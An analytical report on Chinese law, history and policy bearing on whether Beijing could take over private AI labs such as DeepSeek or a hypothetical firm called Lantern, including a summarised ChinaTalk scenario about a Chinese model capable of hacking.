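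The state usually took over a firm through a contract to transfer shares. The state buyer often kept its stake below 30%, because a buyer that passes that level must normally offer to buy shares from the other shareholders. It could still gain control if the founder also signed over the voting rights on other shares.

Orient Landscape, a landscaping and environmental company in Beijing, shows how little a buyer could pay for control. In August 2019, a body under the city's Chaoyang district bought 5% of the shares for roughly 790 million yuan. The founders gave it the voting rights to another 16.8%, and an ally of the buyer already held 5%. The founders received cash and kept a stake in the company. Orient Landscape continued to lose money after the rescue and went through a court-supervised restructuring in 2024.

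Other rescued companies did better, and studies disagree about the average effect on performance. These sales were far less harsh on owners than the Shaanxi seizures, since the owners could refuse and received close to the market price. But a founder whose lender was about to sell the shares could not easily hold out for better terms. A lab that had signed buy-back clauses with its investors could be in a similar position if it missed its listing deadline.

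### Two measures that seem to disagree

The Peterson Institute for International Economics, an American think tank, tracks the private sector's share of the total market value of China's 100 largest listed companies. It counts a company as private if the state owns less than 10%.

| Date | Private share of the top 100's market value |
|---|---|
| End of 2010 | 8% |
| Mid-2021 (peak) | 55.4% |
| End of 2021 | 48% |
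| End of 2022 | 42.8% |
| First half of 2024 (low) | 33.5% |
| Second half of 2025 | 40% |

The first and third figures come from *The private sector advances in China* (Huang and Véron 2022), the fourth from Caixin's *Chart of the Day* (2023), and the others from the South China Morning Post. By late 2025 the private sector had regained less than a third of the share it lost after 2021, but its share was still five times as high as in 2010.

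The private share of the value of China's largest companies can fall without the state taking over any of them. Suppose private and state companies are each worth 50 trillion yuan. If private share prices fall by 40% and state share prices do not move, the private share of their combined value drops from 50% to 37.5%. Something like this happened after 2021, as investors sold shares in Alibaba, Tencent and other companies hit by the crackdown. A state investor that raised its stake in a company from 9% to 11% could also move that company out of the private group without gaining control.

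The other measure concerns ties between private owners and the state. *The Rise of State-Connected Private Owners in China* (Bai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2020) used registration records for all Chinese companies to find private owners who had invested alongside the state. By 2019 more than 100,000 private owners had such direct ties and accounted for 15% of China's registered capital. Another 3.5 million had indirect ties, through investing with a connected private owner, and accounted for a further 18%, according to SCCEI's *The Rise of the State-Connected Private Sector in China*. The combined share had risen by almost 20 percentage points since 2000.

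The Peterson count shows that private companies grew much larger in the 2010s, and these records show that the state also became involved with more and more private owners. The largest private owners were the most likely to have the state as a partner. The Peterson count follows the stock market prices of 100 giants, while registered capital covers every company and does not change when share prices fall. The registration data end in 2019, so they cannot be used to check the decline after 2021.

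DeepSeek could receive different labels under these two methods, and neither label would show who controls it. It would probably count as private under the Peterson rule if it were listed, because state-linked investors own about 5% of it. Liang would count as a state-connected owner in the registration records, because the National AI Industry Investment Fund is also a shareholder.

Ties to the state may have helped private companies to grow. Bai, Hsieh and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Special Deals from Special Investors* that the spread of these ties may have added 4.2% a year to private output between 2000 and 2019. They suggest that a state investor can give its partner favourable treatment, and that the partner can pass some of the benefit on to others. The estimate comes from a model, and officials may have chosen partners that would have done well anyway. Still, many owners seem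 to have wanted a state investor, which is a reason to doubt that every state stake is a step towards a takeover.

### Whether the state has ever taken a healthy technology leader

Since the 1950s, the private companies that the state has taken over have usually been short of money, dependent on natural resources, part of the financial system or run by someone in disgrace. Anbang fits three of these descriptions. The Shaanxi wells fit only one, which suggests that a profitable business can be at risk when it uses something the state considers its own. Officials might one day see computing power or a very capable model in the same way. Unlike a mine, though, a lab may stop being productive when its owner leaves.

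The 1956 campaign took in nearly all private firms, including technology leaders. The chemical company Yongli had been one of China's most advanced manufacturers. Its chief engineer, Hou Debang, developed an improved way of making soda ash, a raw material for glass. Yongli became a joint state-private company in 1952, before the general campaign. It needed money and had sought the government's help, so even in this case the state did not clearly seize a healthy company.

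In recent decades, the closest case is Honor, a successful smartphone brand that Huawei sold in November 2020 to a new company backed by more than 30 Honor dealers and a technology group owned by the city of Shenzhen. Huawei kept no shares. It sold Honor under pressure from US sanctions, which had cut off its supply of chips, rather than because Chinese officials took the brand from an unwilling owner. The sale allowed Honor to buy chips again. It also shows that foreign pressure can move a strong technology business into state-backed ownership, which could matter to an AI lab if sanctions threatened its survival.

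OriginWater was a leader in membranes for cleaning water when a central state-owned enterprise took control of it in 2020. Large public projects had strained its finances and its founder had pledged shares as collateral for loans, so the purchase looks more like the other rescues of that period than a seizure of important technology.

By contrast, the city of Hefei had great leverage over the electric carmaker NIO but did not take it over, settling for jobs, suppliers and a profit. NIO was close to running out of cash in April 2020 when investors led by the city agreed to put 7 billion yuan into its main Chinese business for 24.1% of the shares. NIO moved its China headquarters to Hefei. When its fortunes improved, it bought back much of the stake, and its founder remained in control.

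Since China's market reforms began in 1978, there has been no clear case of the state taking over a healthy private technology leader against its owner's will. Some takeovers could have happened quietly, through sales that the founders described as voluntary. The record is also short, because China had few private companies near the technological frontier before the 2000s, and none of them had anything as powerful as AGI. This record is good evidence of what Beijing does with a successful technology company in ordinary times, but much weaker evidence of what it would do with a lab that China's leaders considered vital to national survival.

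## What Chinese law lets the state take or command

Chinese law gives officials clear powers to use a company's buildings and machines in an emergency, and vaguer powers over its staff and software. No statute plainly lets them take the shares of a healthy technology company. The law distinguishes expropriation, in which the state becomes the owner of property, from requisition, in which the state uses property and then returns it.

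### Taking property in peacetime

Article 13 of the constitution makes citizens' lawful private property "inviolable" but allows the state to expropriate or requisition it in the public interest, in accordance with law and with compensation. It gives no procedure, so officials also need a statute. Under the Legislation Law, only the national legislature or its standing committee can make rules for taking property that does not belong to the state, unless they authorize the State Council to do so. The CAC therefore could not give itself the power to seize a lab by issuing a regulation.

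Article 245 of the Civil Code lets the state requisition movable or immovable property from organizations and individuals for emergency needs such as disaster relief and epidemic control, but the state must return the property after use and pay compensation. The Emergency Response Law gives this power to governments at county level and above in events including threats to public safety. Beijing's city government could plausibly use that law to requisition servers temporarily from Lantern, the hypothetical chatbot maker, after a serious AI-enabled cyberattack.

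Neither law is well suited to taking over an AI company. Researchers are not property, and shares are neither movable nor immovable property. The Civil Code deals with shares separately. It also mentions data separately, so model weights are hard to bring under Article 245.

### What mobilization adds

The strongest powers are in the National Defence Mobilization Law, which China revised in August 2026. According to China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026), the new version has 82 articles and took effect on 1 October. The law's purpose is to turn economic and social strength into military strength, according to the official text in 党建网's *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026).

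The legislature's standing committee can order full or partial mobilization when it finds a threat to China's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security or "development interests". If a direct threat requires an immediate response, the State Council and the Central Military Commission can act without waiting for the committee's decision, while reporting to it. OSW's *Nowelizacja Ustawy o mobilizacji obronnej ChRL* (2026), a Polish analysis, concludes that the revision of the defense mobilization law in effect removes state bodies from the decision. Formally, however, state bodies still propose and order mobilization, under the Party's leadership.

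The 2010 version of the law did not include "development interests" as a ground for mobilization. Kwiatkowski points out in *China's New Mobilisation Law Learns From Russia* that the term is undefined and could cover sanctions or export controls. If so, it could also cover an American breakthrough in AGI, and Beijing could mobilize without waiting for a war. But mobilization would alarm other governments and disrupt the economy, so Beijing would have strong reasons not to use it just to get control of one company.

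Once mobilization begins, governments at county level and above may expropriate or requisition civilian resources if their reserves cannot meet the need in time, according to CPPR's *China National Defense Mobilization law*. The April 2026 draft allowed only requisition, and legislators added expropriation before passing the law. The draft defined civilian resources as facilities, equipment, premises and other materials. That definition clearly covers AI chips and data centres, but it does not obviously cover shares. The National Defence Law of 2020 has a broader list, which ends with "other properties" in China Daily's English text, *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020). Officials could try to argue that this phrase includes shares, although everything else on the list is something an army could use.

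Software comes under a different rule, which requires companies that supply technology, data or software for military production to put that work first during mobilization. If a drone maker with a military contract used Lantern's model, Lantern would have to serve the drone maker before its own commercial customers. The rule would not require Lantern to hand over its weights, and it would not clearly apply if Lantern had no customers in military production. But the law also requires every organization to complete the mobilization tasks that the state sets, and officials could use this duty to demand much more.

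Li Weihai, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, told a military newspaper that the revised National Defence Mobilization Law extends mobilization to data support and the scheduling of computing power (佟, *专家解读新修订的国防动员法*, 2026). In the same interview, Xu Kui of the National Defence University listed AI among the fields in which the state will develop mobilization forces. These comments show that military planners are thinking about computing power, but they don't give the state any legal authority over it.

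The draft let governments call up men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 for "defence service", which means supporting military operations, dealing with war damage or helping to keep order. People with special technical skills could serve beyond those ages. Those called up would keep their normal pay, and their employers would have to release them. Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026) lists the industries in which organizations themselves owe this service. The list includes telecommunications and cybersecurity but not AI. The state could probably assign a lab's engineers to military work in a crisis, but ordinary AGI research would be harder to describe as defence service.

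Hoffman, in *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization*, argues that China's legal system permanently treats models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 as assets for mobilization. That fairly describes what the state could demand in a crisis. Companies' peacetime duties are much lighter, and the most useful to Beijing may be answering an official statistical survey of what the country could mobilize. The revised law requires companies in the survey to answer truthfully and completely, and under the draft, a company that kept refusing could be fined. Beijing could use the survey to find out how many chips each lab has and where they are, which it would need to know before pooling them.

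### The duty to help intelligence agencies

The National Intelligence Law of 2017 applies even when there is no emergency. Article 7 requires organizations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with" intelligence work and to keep what they learn about it secret. The intelligence arms of the state security ministry, the police and the military can ask for help. With approval, their officers can read or collect relevant files. They can also requisition vehicles, communications equipment and premises, but must return them and pay for any losses. People who obstruct them can be detained for up to 15 days.

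An intelligence officer could therefore ask Lantern for early access to a model or a copy of its weights, and Lantern would have little chance of refusing. Outsiders would be unlikely to learn of the request, because the law requires secrecy. The duty covers intelligence work, so it is a poor basis for directing a lab's research over the next two years. It also gives the agency no shares or board seat.

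| Legal route | Shares | Computers | Staff | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution, Article 13 | Only through another law | Only through another law | No | Only through another law |
| Emergency requisition | No | Yes, temporarily | No | Probably not |
| Defence mobilization | Not clearly | Yes, temporarily or permanently | Yes, for defence service | Possibly, through duties to supply software or complete assigned tasks |
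| National Intelligence Law | No | Communications equipment, temporarily | Must assist | Probably, as a copy |

### What a private company can enforce

The Private Economy Promotion Law, in force since 20 May 2025, promises private companies equal treatment and fair access to markets. It protects their property and their right to run their own business, and encourages them to take part in national research projects. If officials expropriate or requisition a company's property, they must meet the legal conditions, follow the legal procedures and pay fair compensation.

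These promises do little to help a company resist the state. The law does not forbid expropriation, and officials who violate the law mainly face discipline from their superiors and an order to correct the mistake. To sue, a company would use the Administrative Litigation Law, which covers expropriation, requisition, compensation and interference with business decisions.

That law would help Lantern most in a dispute with a district government that had borrowed its servers and paid too little. The law excludes "acts of state" in defence and foreign affairs, so a court could refuse to hear a challenge to mobilization itself. Decisions under the foreign investment security review, such as the one on Manus, are final by law. Lantern also could not bring an administrative lawsuit against a Party body that had privately given the order.

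Courts can refuse to hear cases that the law allows, as the provincial high court did when Shaanxi's oil investors tried to sue. A lab might win more money from a local government, but a Chinese court would be very unlikely to stop a takeover that the Party's top leaders had approved.

### Four ways to take Lantern

Suppose the state wants control of Lantern, which is worth $5 billion. Foreign investors own 60% of Lantern Cayman, and the founder and staff own the rest. The founder and a colleague own Lantern Beijing, which has the licences, the chatbot and the chips. VIE contracts tie Lantern Beijing to Lantern Cayman's consulting firm, which employs the researchers and owns the models.

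**Purchase.** A state company could buy all of Lantern Cayman for about $5 billion. It would get both Chinese companies with their contracts intact, and the foreign investors would receive $3 billion. Nobody would have a strong legal complaint unless officials had threatened the sellers. The public would bear the cost, and some researchers might leave. This works for a company of Lantern's size, but buying DeepSeek would cost roughly ten times the National AI Industry Investment Fund's entire capital.

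**Forced share transfer.** Officials could instead press the founder and the colleague to sign over Lantern Beijing for a token price. The state would get the licences, chatbot and chips, but not the researchers or the models. The two owners have also pledged their shares to the consulting firm, and under the Civil Code they cannot transfer pledged shares without its consent. If the founder runs that firm too, officials could press the founder to give its consent. Otherwise, they would need a court to declare the contracts void.

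The foreign investors would lose the most. Their company would still own the consulting firm, but that firm would have lost its main source of income. They could sue the founder for breaking the contracts, though the founder's assets may be in China. A claim against the Chinese state would be harder. The United States has no investment treaty with China. Singapore has one, but it allows arbitration only over the amount of compensation, and the investors would first have to show that it protects their indirect interest in Lantern.

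If the state wanted the researchers and models too, it would have to take the consulting firm, which is openly foreign-owned. The Foreign Investment Law permits this only in special circumstances, in the public interest and with timely, fair compensation. Foreign investors therefore have stronger legal protection in the firm that employs the researchers than in the company that holds the licences.

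The Cyberspace Administration of China could withdraw Lantern's licence to offer its chatbot to the public. This would not transfer any property to the state, but it could make the founder more willing to sell. Under the Administrative Licensing Law, officials who withdraw a valid licence in the public interest must compensate the company for its losses. They generally owe nothing if they cancel it because the company broke the rules, which gives them a reason to look for a violation. Users would lose the service, investors would lose much of their money, and researchers could leave for a competitor.

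**Wartime requisition.** During mobilization, a local government could immediately take over Lantern's data centre, whoever owned the company. Kwiatkowski finds no exemption for foreign-invested companies. The state would get the computing power and could assign some engineers to defence service, but shareholders would keep their shares. The state could keep the chips only by expropriating them.

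The two sides would probably disagree about compensation. Suppose Lantern spends $200 million renting other computers, and the delay to its next model cuts the company's value by $2 billion. The National Defence Law covers "direct economic losses", which should include the rent but probably not the fall in value. Kwiatkowski notes that the revised mobilization law provides for "fair and reasonable" compensation, an improvement on the 2010 version, but no longer commits the state to pay for converting requisitioned property to military use.

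Purchase is the only one of the four that would give the state the whole lab in working order. Requisition is the best way to get chips quickly. A forced transfer would give the state a chatbot but no one to improve it. A cooperative founder could make any of the four easier, for example by telling the researchers to move to a state company.

### Whether the law matters if the Party is above it

Arguably, none of these rules would stop the Party. Domino Theory's *New law prepares Chinese society for wartime crisis* describes the courts as not meaningfully independent and the legislature as a rubber stamp, but it also notes that Beijing often uses national laws to formalize existing practices.

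For example, the Party decided in 2019 to reform the mobilization system. In October 2021, the legislature's standing committee formally suspended parts of the mobilization law so that the reform could go ahead, and in 2026 it rewrote the law to match. The old law did not stop the Party from changing the system, but Beijing still took the trouble to change the law. It could do the same for AI, and a statute allowing the state to take shares in AI companies might not take long, since the revised mobilization law went from published draft to adoption in four months.

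The law affects how Beijing acts more than whether it acts. Beijing used the Insurance Law to take over Anbang and the foreign investment review to undo the sale of Manus. Local officials need a legal basis to justify spending public money and to protect themselves if their superiors later change course. So they are likely to choose a purchase, a licence decision or a security review, which have established procedures, over an expropriation that no statute clearly allows.

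The choice of route also affects investors in other companies. If a court declared Lantern's contracts void because VIEs are unlawful in general, investors in Alibaba and Tencent would have reason to fear losing their money. A ruling that Lantern's founder had broken some other law would alarm them much less. If Beijing wanted to take a lab with foreign shareholders, it would therefore have a strong reason to buy them out or to treat the case as an exception.

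## How China's leaders see AGI and private control of it

China's leaders would have little reason to use these legal routes to take over a healthy lab unless they expected AGI and did not trust private companies to control it. They have spoken at length about AI, but they rarely mention AGI and have said almost nothing about who should own the labs.

### Five official texts

| Text | General intelligence | Use in industry | Safety | Who should own the labs |
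|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi to the Politburo, October 2018 | Frontier research, without the term AGI | Yes | AI should be safe and controllable | Nothing |
| Xi to the Politburo, April 2025 | Frontier research, without the term AGI | Yes | Early warning and emergency response | Nothing, but companies should lead innovation |
| "AI Plus" plan, August 2025 | Advanced models and agents, without the term AGI | Main subject | Brief | Nothing |
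| Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | "Explore development paths" of AGI | Main subject | Detailed | Nothing |
| Xi's World AI Conference speech, July 2026 | "Thinking machines", but no AGI in the four main points | Yes | One of the four main points | Nothing, but praise for both market and government |

In 2018 Xi called AI a strategic lever for winning the global competition in technology, and urged scientists to explore its "uncharted zones". In April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1, he wanted China to seize the lead in AI and to build hardware and software that it could control. He also called for an innovation system "led by enterprises", in Johnson's translation. That is the closest any of the texts comes to a view on who should run the labs. The phrase favours companies over ministries, but "enterprises" includes state-owned companies.

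The State Council's AI Plus plan set goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035. It predicted a "revolutionary leap in productive forces" and encouraged companies to build their whole business around AI. It also called for large models for scientific research.

The Five-Year Plan was the first of these texts to use the Chinese term for AGI. China will "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence", in the official English of Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). The clause comes at the end of a list of technologies that includes AI agents and robots. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) examines all 30 mentions of AI in the plan and finds this wording deliberately cautious, since it implies neither a date nor confidence in any one method. The plan also calls for developing general and industry-specific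 models side by side. Its safety passages cover registration, monitoring and emergency response, but the only risks it names are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy.

Xi gave his first in-person speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. He encouraged open source and cooperation, and insisted that AI must always stay "under human control" (Xi 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS identifies this as Xi's first known reference to loss of control over AI in particular, though in January he had raised the risk for future technologies in general. Arcesati doubts that he meant the dangers of superintelligence that Western researchers discuss.

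Xi ended with a saying from the *Discourses on Salt and Iron*, the record of a Chinese court debate in 81 BC. The Han state had already made salt and iron into monopolies, and its critics wanted it to give them up. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, staff writer Irene Zhang suggested a parallel with AI. She described the Han dynasty as deciding how much to extract from two largely private industries, which is closer to the reverse of what happened. The saying is about adapting to circumstances, so it is little evidence of Xi's plans for the labs.

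### The dispute over Beijing's interest in AGI

In an article for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, Johnson argues that AGI has moved from a distant research goal to the centre of Chinese strategy. The State Council's 2017 AI plan included "general" AI models and theory in its definition of new-generation AI. Johnson therefore concludes that Xi's later calls for breakthroughs in new-generation AI covered AGI even when he did not name it.

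Johnson's more direct evidence comes from local programmes. In 2023 Beijing's city government promised to explore "new paths toward AGI", and in April 2025 Shanghai listed subfields of AGI that included robotics and brain-inspired AI. Johnson also argues that pursuing AGI is compatible with spreading AI through industry, because practical uses bring in money and public support, which help to pay for frontier research. An official emphasis on factories would therefore not mean indifference to AGI.

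Chan (2026) gives the best-developed reply in *Does China care about AGI?*, which examines many of the same texts. Chan notes that the 2017 plan mentions general AI once, in passing, that AI Plus does not refer directly to AGI, and that Xi did not mention it in April 2025. The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI". After the Politburo used the term at a 2023 meeting, *People's Daily* explained it by contrasting it with specialized AI, which can do only particular tasks. Chan finds that local plans use the terms AI and AGI almost interchangeably.

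Johnson's method makes the claim hard to test. If every reference to new-generation AI counts as a reference to AGI, no official text could show a lack of interest in AGI. But the same *People's Daily* article also weakens Chan's point about translation. It equated general AI with "strong AI" and described a system that could reason in a human-like way and solve unfamiliar problems creatively, which is close to what an American lab would call AGI.

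Chan was also writing a month before the Five-Year Plan. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls the plan's AGI clause the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. The clause is evidence that Beijing is paying attention to AGI, but not that it considers AGI urgent. A contributor to the forum discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* pointed out that AGI gets less than half a sentence in the 140-page document.

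On balance, Chinese officials want more general AI, but their published texts contain no sign that they expect it soon or think whoever gets it first will have a lasting advantage. A state takeover of AI companies depends much more on those two beliefs than on wanting the technology. Several Chinese AI leaders think China could catch up if the United States built it first. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, argued in early 2026 that Chinese teams can quickly copy a method once someone has proved it works.

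Lab founders talk about AGI far more openly than officials do. Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that DeepSeek's goal was AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has described a path to self-improving superintelligence. Chan cites this openness as evidence against a secret national project, because a government that wanted to hide its interest in AGI would probably stop founders from talking about it. The founders' openness also means that China's leaders could adopt their ideas quickly, since the leaders already meet with them.

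Even if Johnson is right, the state would not necessarily take over AI companies. In Johnson's account, the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn breakthroughs into products. A government can make AGI a national goal and still leave private companies to pursue it, as the direction view predicts.

There is also little recent evidence that leaders want to take the labs out of private hands. In his March 2026 report to the legislature, Premier Li Qiang boasted that Chinese models led the world in open source. Private companies had built most of the well-known ones. Li had also invited MiniMax's founder to a meeting weeks after the company's stock market listing. But this support may not last, since the Party also welcomed Jack Ma's success before it decided that his company, Ant, was a risk.

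### Three paths for a Chinese model that can hack

A model with exceptional hacking skills could test the leaders' trust in private labs well before AGI. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, published in July 2026, presents a scenario in which Zhipu builds such a model, GLM 6, with abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos. The piece describes three paths that could follow.

On the first path, Zhipu publishes the weights within hours of announcing the model. Within days, security experts find that the model can discover unknown software flaws. Foreign companies rush to adopt it because it is cheap and excellent, and Zhipu's value approaches $500 billion. Beijing fears attacks on Chinese companies but likes the chance to undercut American labs, and it cannot recall the weights anyway. It accepts the damage and starts testing later models for hacking ability before their release.

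The second path follows Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos so they could fix their own systems first. Zhipu notices the danger and proposes a similar scheme to the CAC. Ministries and important state companies, such as the electricity grid operator, get the model first. They look for weaknesses in their own systems, and the state security ministry looks for ones it can exploit abroad.

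Two months later, provincial governments and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei get access. A wider release takes much longer, because no official wants to be blamed for an attack that follows it. The public finally gets a weakened open model, and Zhipu sells access to a stronger one. Lily Ottinger, a co-author, expects the labs to resist this path because they would have to hand their best work to competitors. That was a smaller problem for Anthropic, since Microsoft and most of its other partners were not building rival frontier models.

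On the third path, called nationalization, the CAC demands that companies report every major model update and give the government first access. The security services recognize GLM 6 as a weapon. Zhipu agrees to supply the full model only to the government, in return for a lucrative contract, and releases a weakened version to everyone else. Officials persuade other labs to sign over computing power to Zhipu. Officials also vet the researchers who work on government projects and take their passports.

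Despite its name, this path is mostly control without ownership. Zhipu keeps its shareholders and continues to sell products. The other labs come closer to absorption, because they lose much of their computing power to a national project. A forecast that the state would actually acquire Zhipu should therefore get lower odds than the authors give this path:

| Author | Open release | Restricted access | Nationalization |
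|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan Schneider | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib Zakaria | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily Ottinger | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene Zhang | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Average | 32.5% | 45% | 22.5% |

Schneider thinks Xi learned from the technology crackdown that the state cannot produce frontier breakthroughs by itself. Ottinger doubts that the Party would expect state involvement to improve on what private labs have achieved. But Schneider doubts that the labs' best models will stay open, because the benefits of openness, such as goodwill abroad, are spread thinly, while the harm falls on influential security agencies. Zakaria thinks open release is more likely to continue than Schneider does, because Moonshot had just launched Kimi K3 without visible interference.

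Irene Zhang bases her much higher figure for nationalization on China's history of secret projects, including its nuclear weapons and the hidden industrial cities of the 1960s. A model is easier to hide than a factory, and outsiders do not know how much computing power China has. China also has few top researchers, so officials would find it easier to absorb part of an existing lab than to build a secret one. Because there are so many labs, Beijing could keep one company's best model for itself and leave the other labs to compete abroad. This is a good answer to the claim that China would lose too much business through secrecy, but only until a second lab catches up.

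The authors also expect the gap with the United States to matter. Ottinger thinks a large American lead would make open release more likely, because the dangerous abilities would already be in use and Beijing would want its companies to catch up. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, falling behind pushes China's leader into a takeover.

Their forecasts are informed guesses by four colleagues, and none of the paths has been tested. The forecasts also depend on how much harm an open model could do. Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, argues that only organizations with a lot of computing power could use such a large model, so governments could watch the data centres instead of closing the model. Zakaria puts the cost of running one at a couple of million dollars, which a successful criminal group could afford.

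### Whether Beijing would notice in time

Beijing can restrict or seize a dangerous model before release only if it knows what the model can do. Zakaria doubts that it would know, because the tests the CAC requires do not cover hacking. The lab would have to warn officials, and they would have to believe the warning.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment disagrees. In the ChinaTalk podcast episode *China's Mythos Moment*, he describes regular contact between the CAC and the companies that goes well beyond the formal tests. A year or two earlier, the CAC was meeting weekly with the companies' policy staff, sometimes just to talk about the news. Sheehan thinks it would be self-destructive for a lab to release a dangerous model without warning the regulator. Xu adds that no Chinese company has skipped the warning so far, even for much weaker models. Schneider offers Didi's New York listing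 as a counterexample.

A warning also depends on the lab understanding its own model. Sheehan says Chinese labs test for extreme risks much less, and less skilfully, than American ones, and no Chinese government institute has built up comparable expertise. Researchers in China gave Ottinger the impression that they would make models only as safe as the law required, because they could not spare the computing power for more. Companies also don't register every new version of a model. The CAC's reported inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot started late, which is another reason to doubt that officials learn everything important from regular contact.

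Beijing would therefore probably hear about a model that its makers knew was dangerous, but could miss one whose makers had not checked for danger. If the lab published the weights before anyone noticed the danger, Beijing would gain much less from taking over the lab, since its rivals would have the model too. Beijing would still get the researchers and control over the next model.

The CAC has begun to close this gap. Sheehan reports that it made MiniMax add safeguards against malicious code during its 2026 campaign against AI abuses, and he expects the agency to add hacking tests to the existing checks. Such tests would improve Beijing's chances of spotting a dangerous model and reduce its need to own the lab.

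### Signs of a shift since July 2026

Shortly before Xi's speech, the commerce ministry discussed overseas access with the labs, including access to unreleased models. Officials also considered making it an offence under the national security law to steal or leak AI technology. China Economic Review's *Beijing weighing up curbing overseas access to top Chinese AI models* (2026) interprets this as a sign that China now treats frontier AI as a critical national asset, as the United States does.

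Sheehan is more cautious, because the officials present reportedly came from the commerce ministry and the NDRC, not from the CAC, which tests models. They may have wanted a veto over foreign deals, like the one China gave itself over TikTok's recommendation algorithm. Around the same time, a Chinese official told a UN meeting in Geneva that open source was an important part of China's approach to AI. The founders of MiniMax and Zhipu also publicly committed to it, perhaps partly to hold off new limits.

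Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a modest but real change in how prominently Xi's speech featured safety, which leaders used to mention near the end. Lu attributes the change to Chinese models getting close to the frontier. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi put development and security side by side, as he has since 2014, and concludes that Beijing has yet to decide how to balance them. Lab leaders at the conference told Asia Society that the government was not pressing them to close their models.

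The export controls that Beijing proposed in October are the firmest step so far. They matter most for open weights, because they cover running a listed model on foreign servers, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). They also apply to AI agents and computing clusters. Stan reported that the CCTV-linked account that announced the registration of DeepSeek and MiniMax also promised that companies could carry on business "as usual". Moonshot's November release suggests that the proposal had not stopped leading labs from publishing their models.

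In February, Chan had named three changes that would suggest Beijing was racing to AGI: buying as many Nvidia chips as possible, centralizing computing power, and turning against open models. By December, only the third had happened, and only in part. Beijing was still approving Nvidia purchases case by case, and there was no public sign that it had taken over data centres from Alibaba or Tencent. Even the limits on open models are ambiguous evidence, because a government worried about hackers or technology leaking abroad would impose them whether or not it believed in AGI. Sheehan doubts that alarm about hacking would lead officials to expect AI that rapidly improves itself.

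American policy could also change Chinese leaders' views. In 2026 the White House temporarily took Anthropic's Claude Fable offline, and OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to customers the government had approved. Sam Altman offered the government 5% of OpenAI. Chinese leaders have not publicly treated any of this as a model for their own labs. In his July speech, Xi opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a complaint China often makes about Washington.

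Beijing borrows American ideas about regulation. Sheehan says its new rules for AI companions drew on bills from California and New York. But the American measures amount to licensing and a possible minority stake, both of which Beijing already uses. They could make tighter control easier to justify, but they are not an example of a government taking over a frontier lab.
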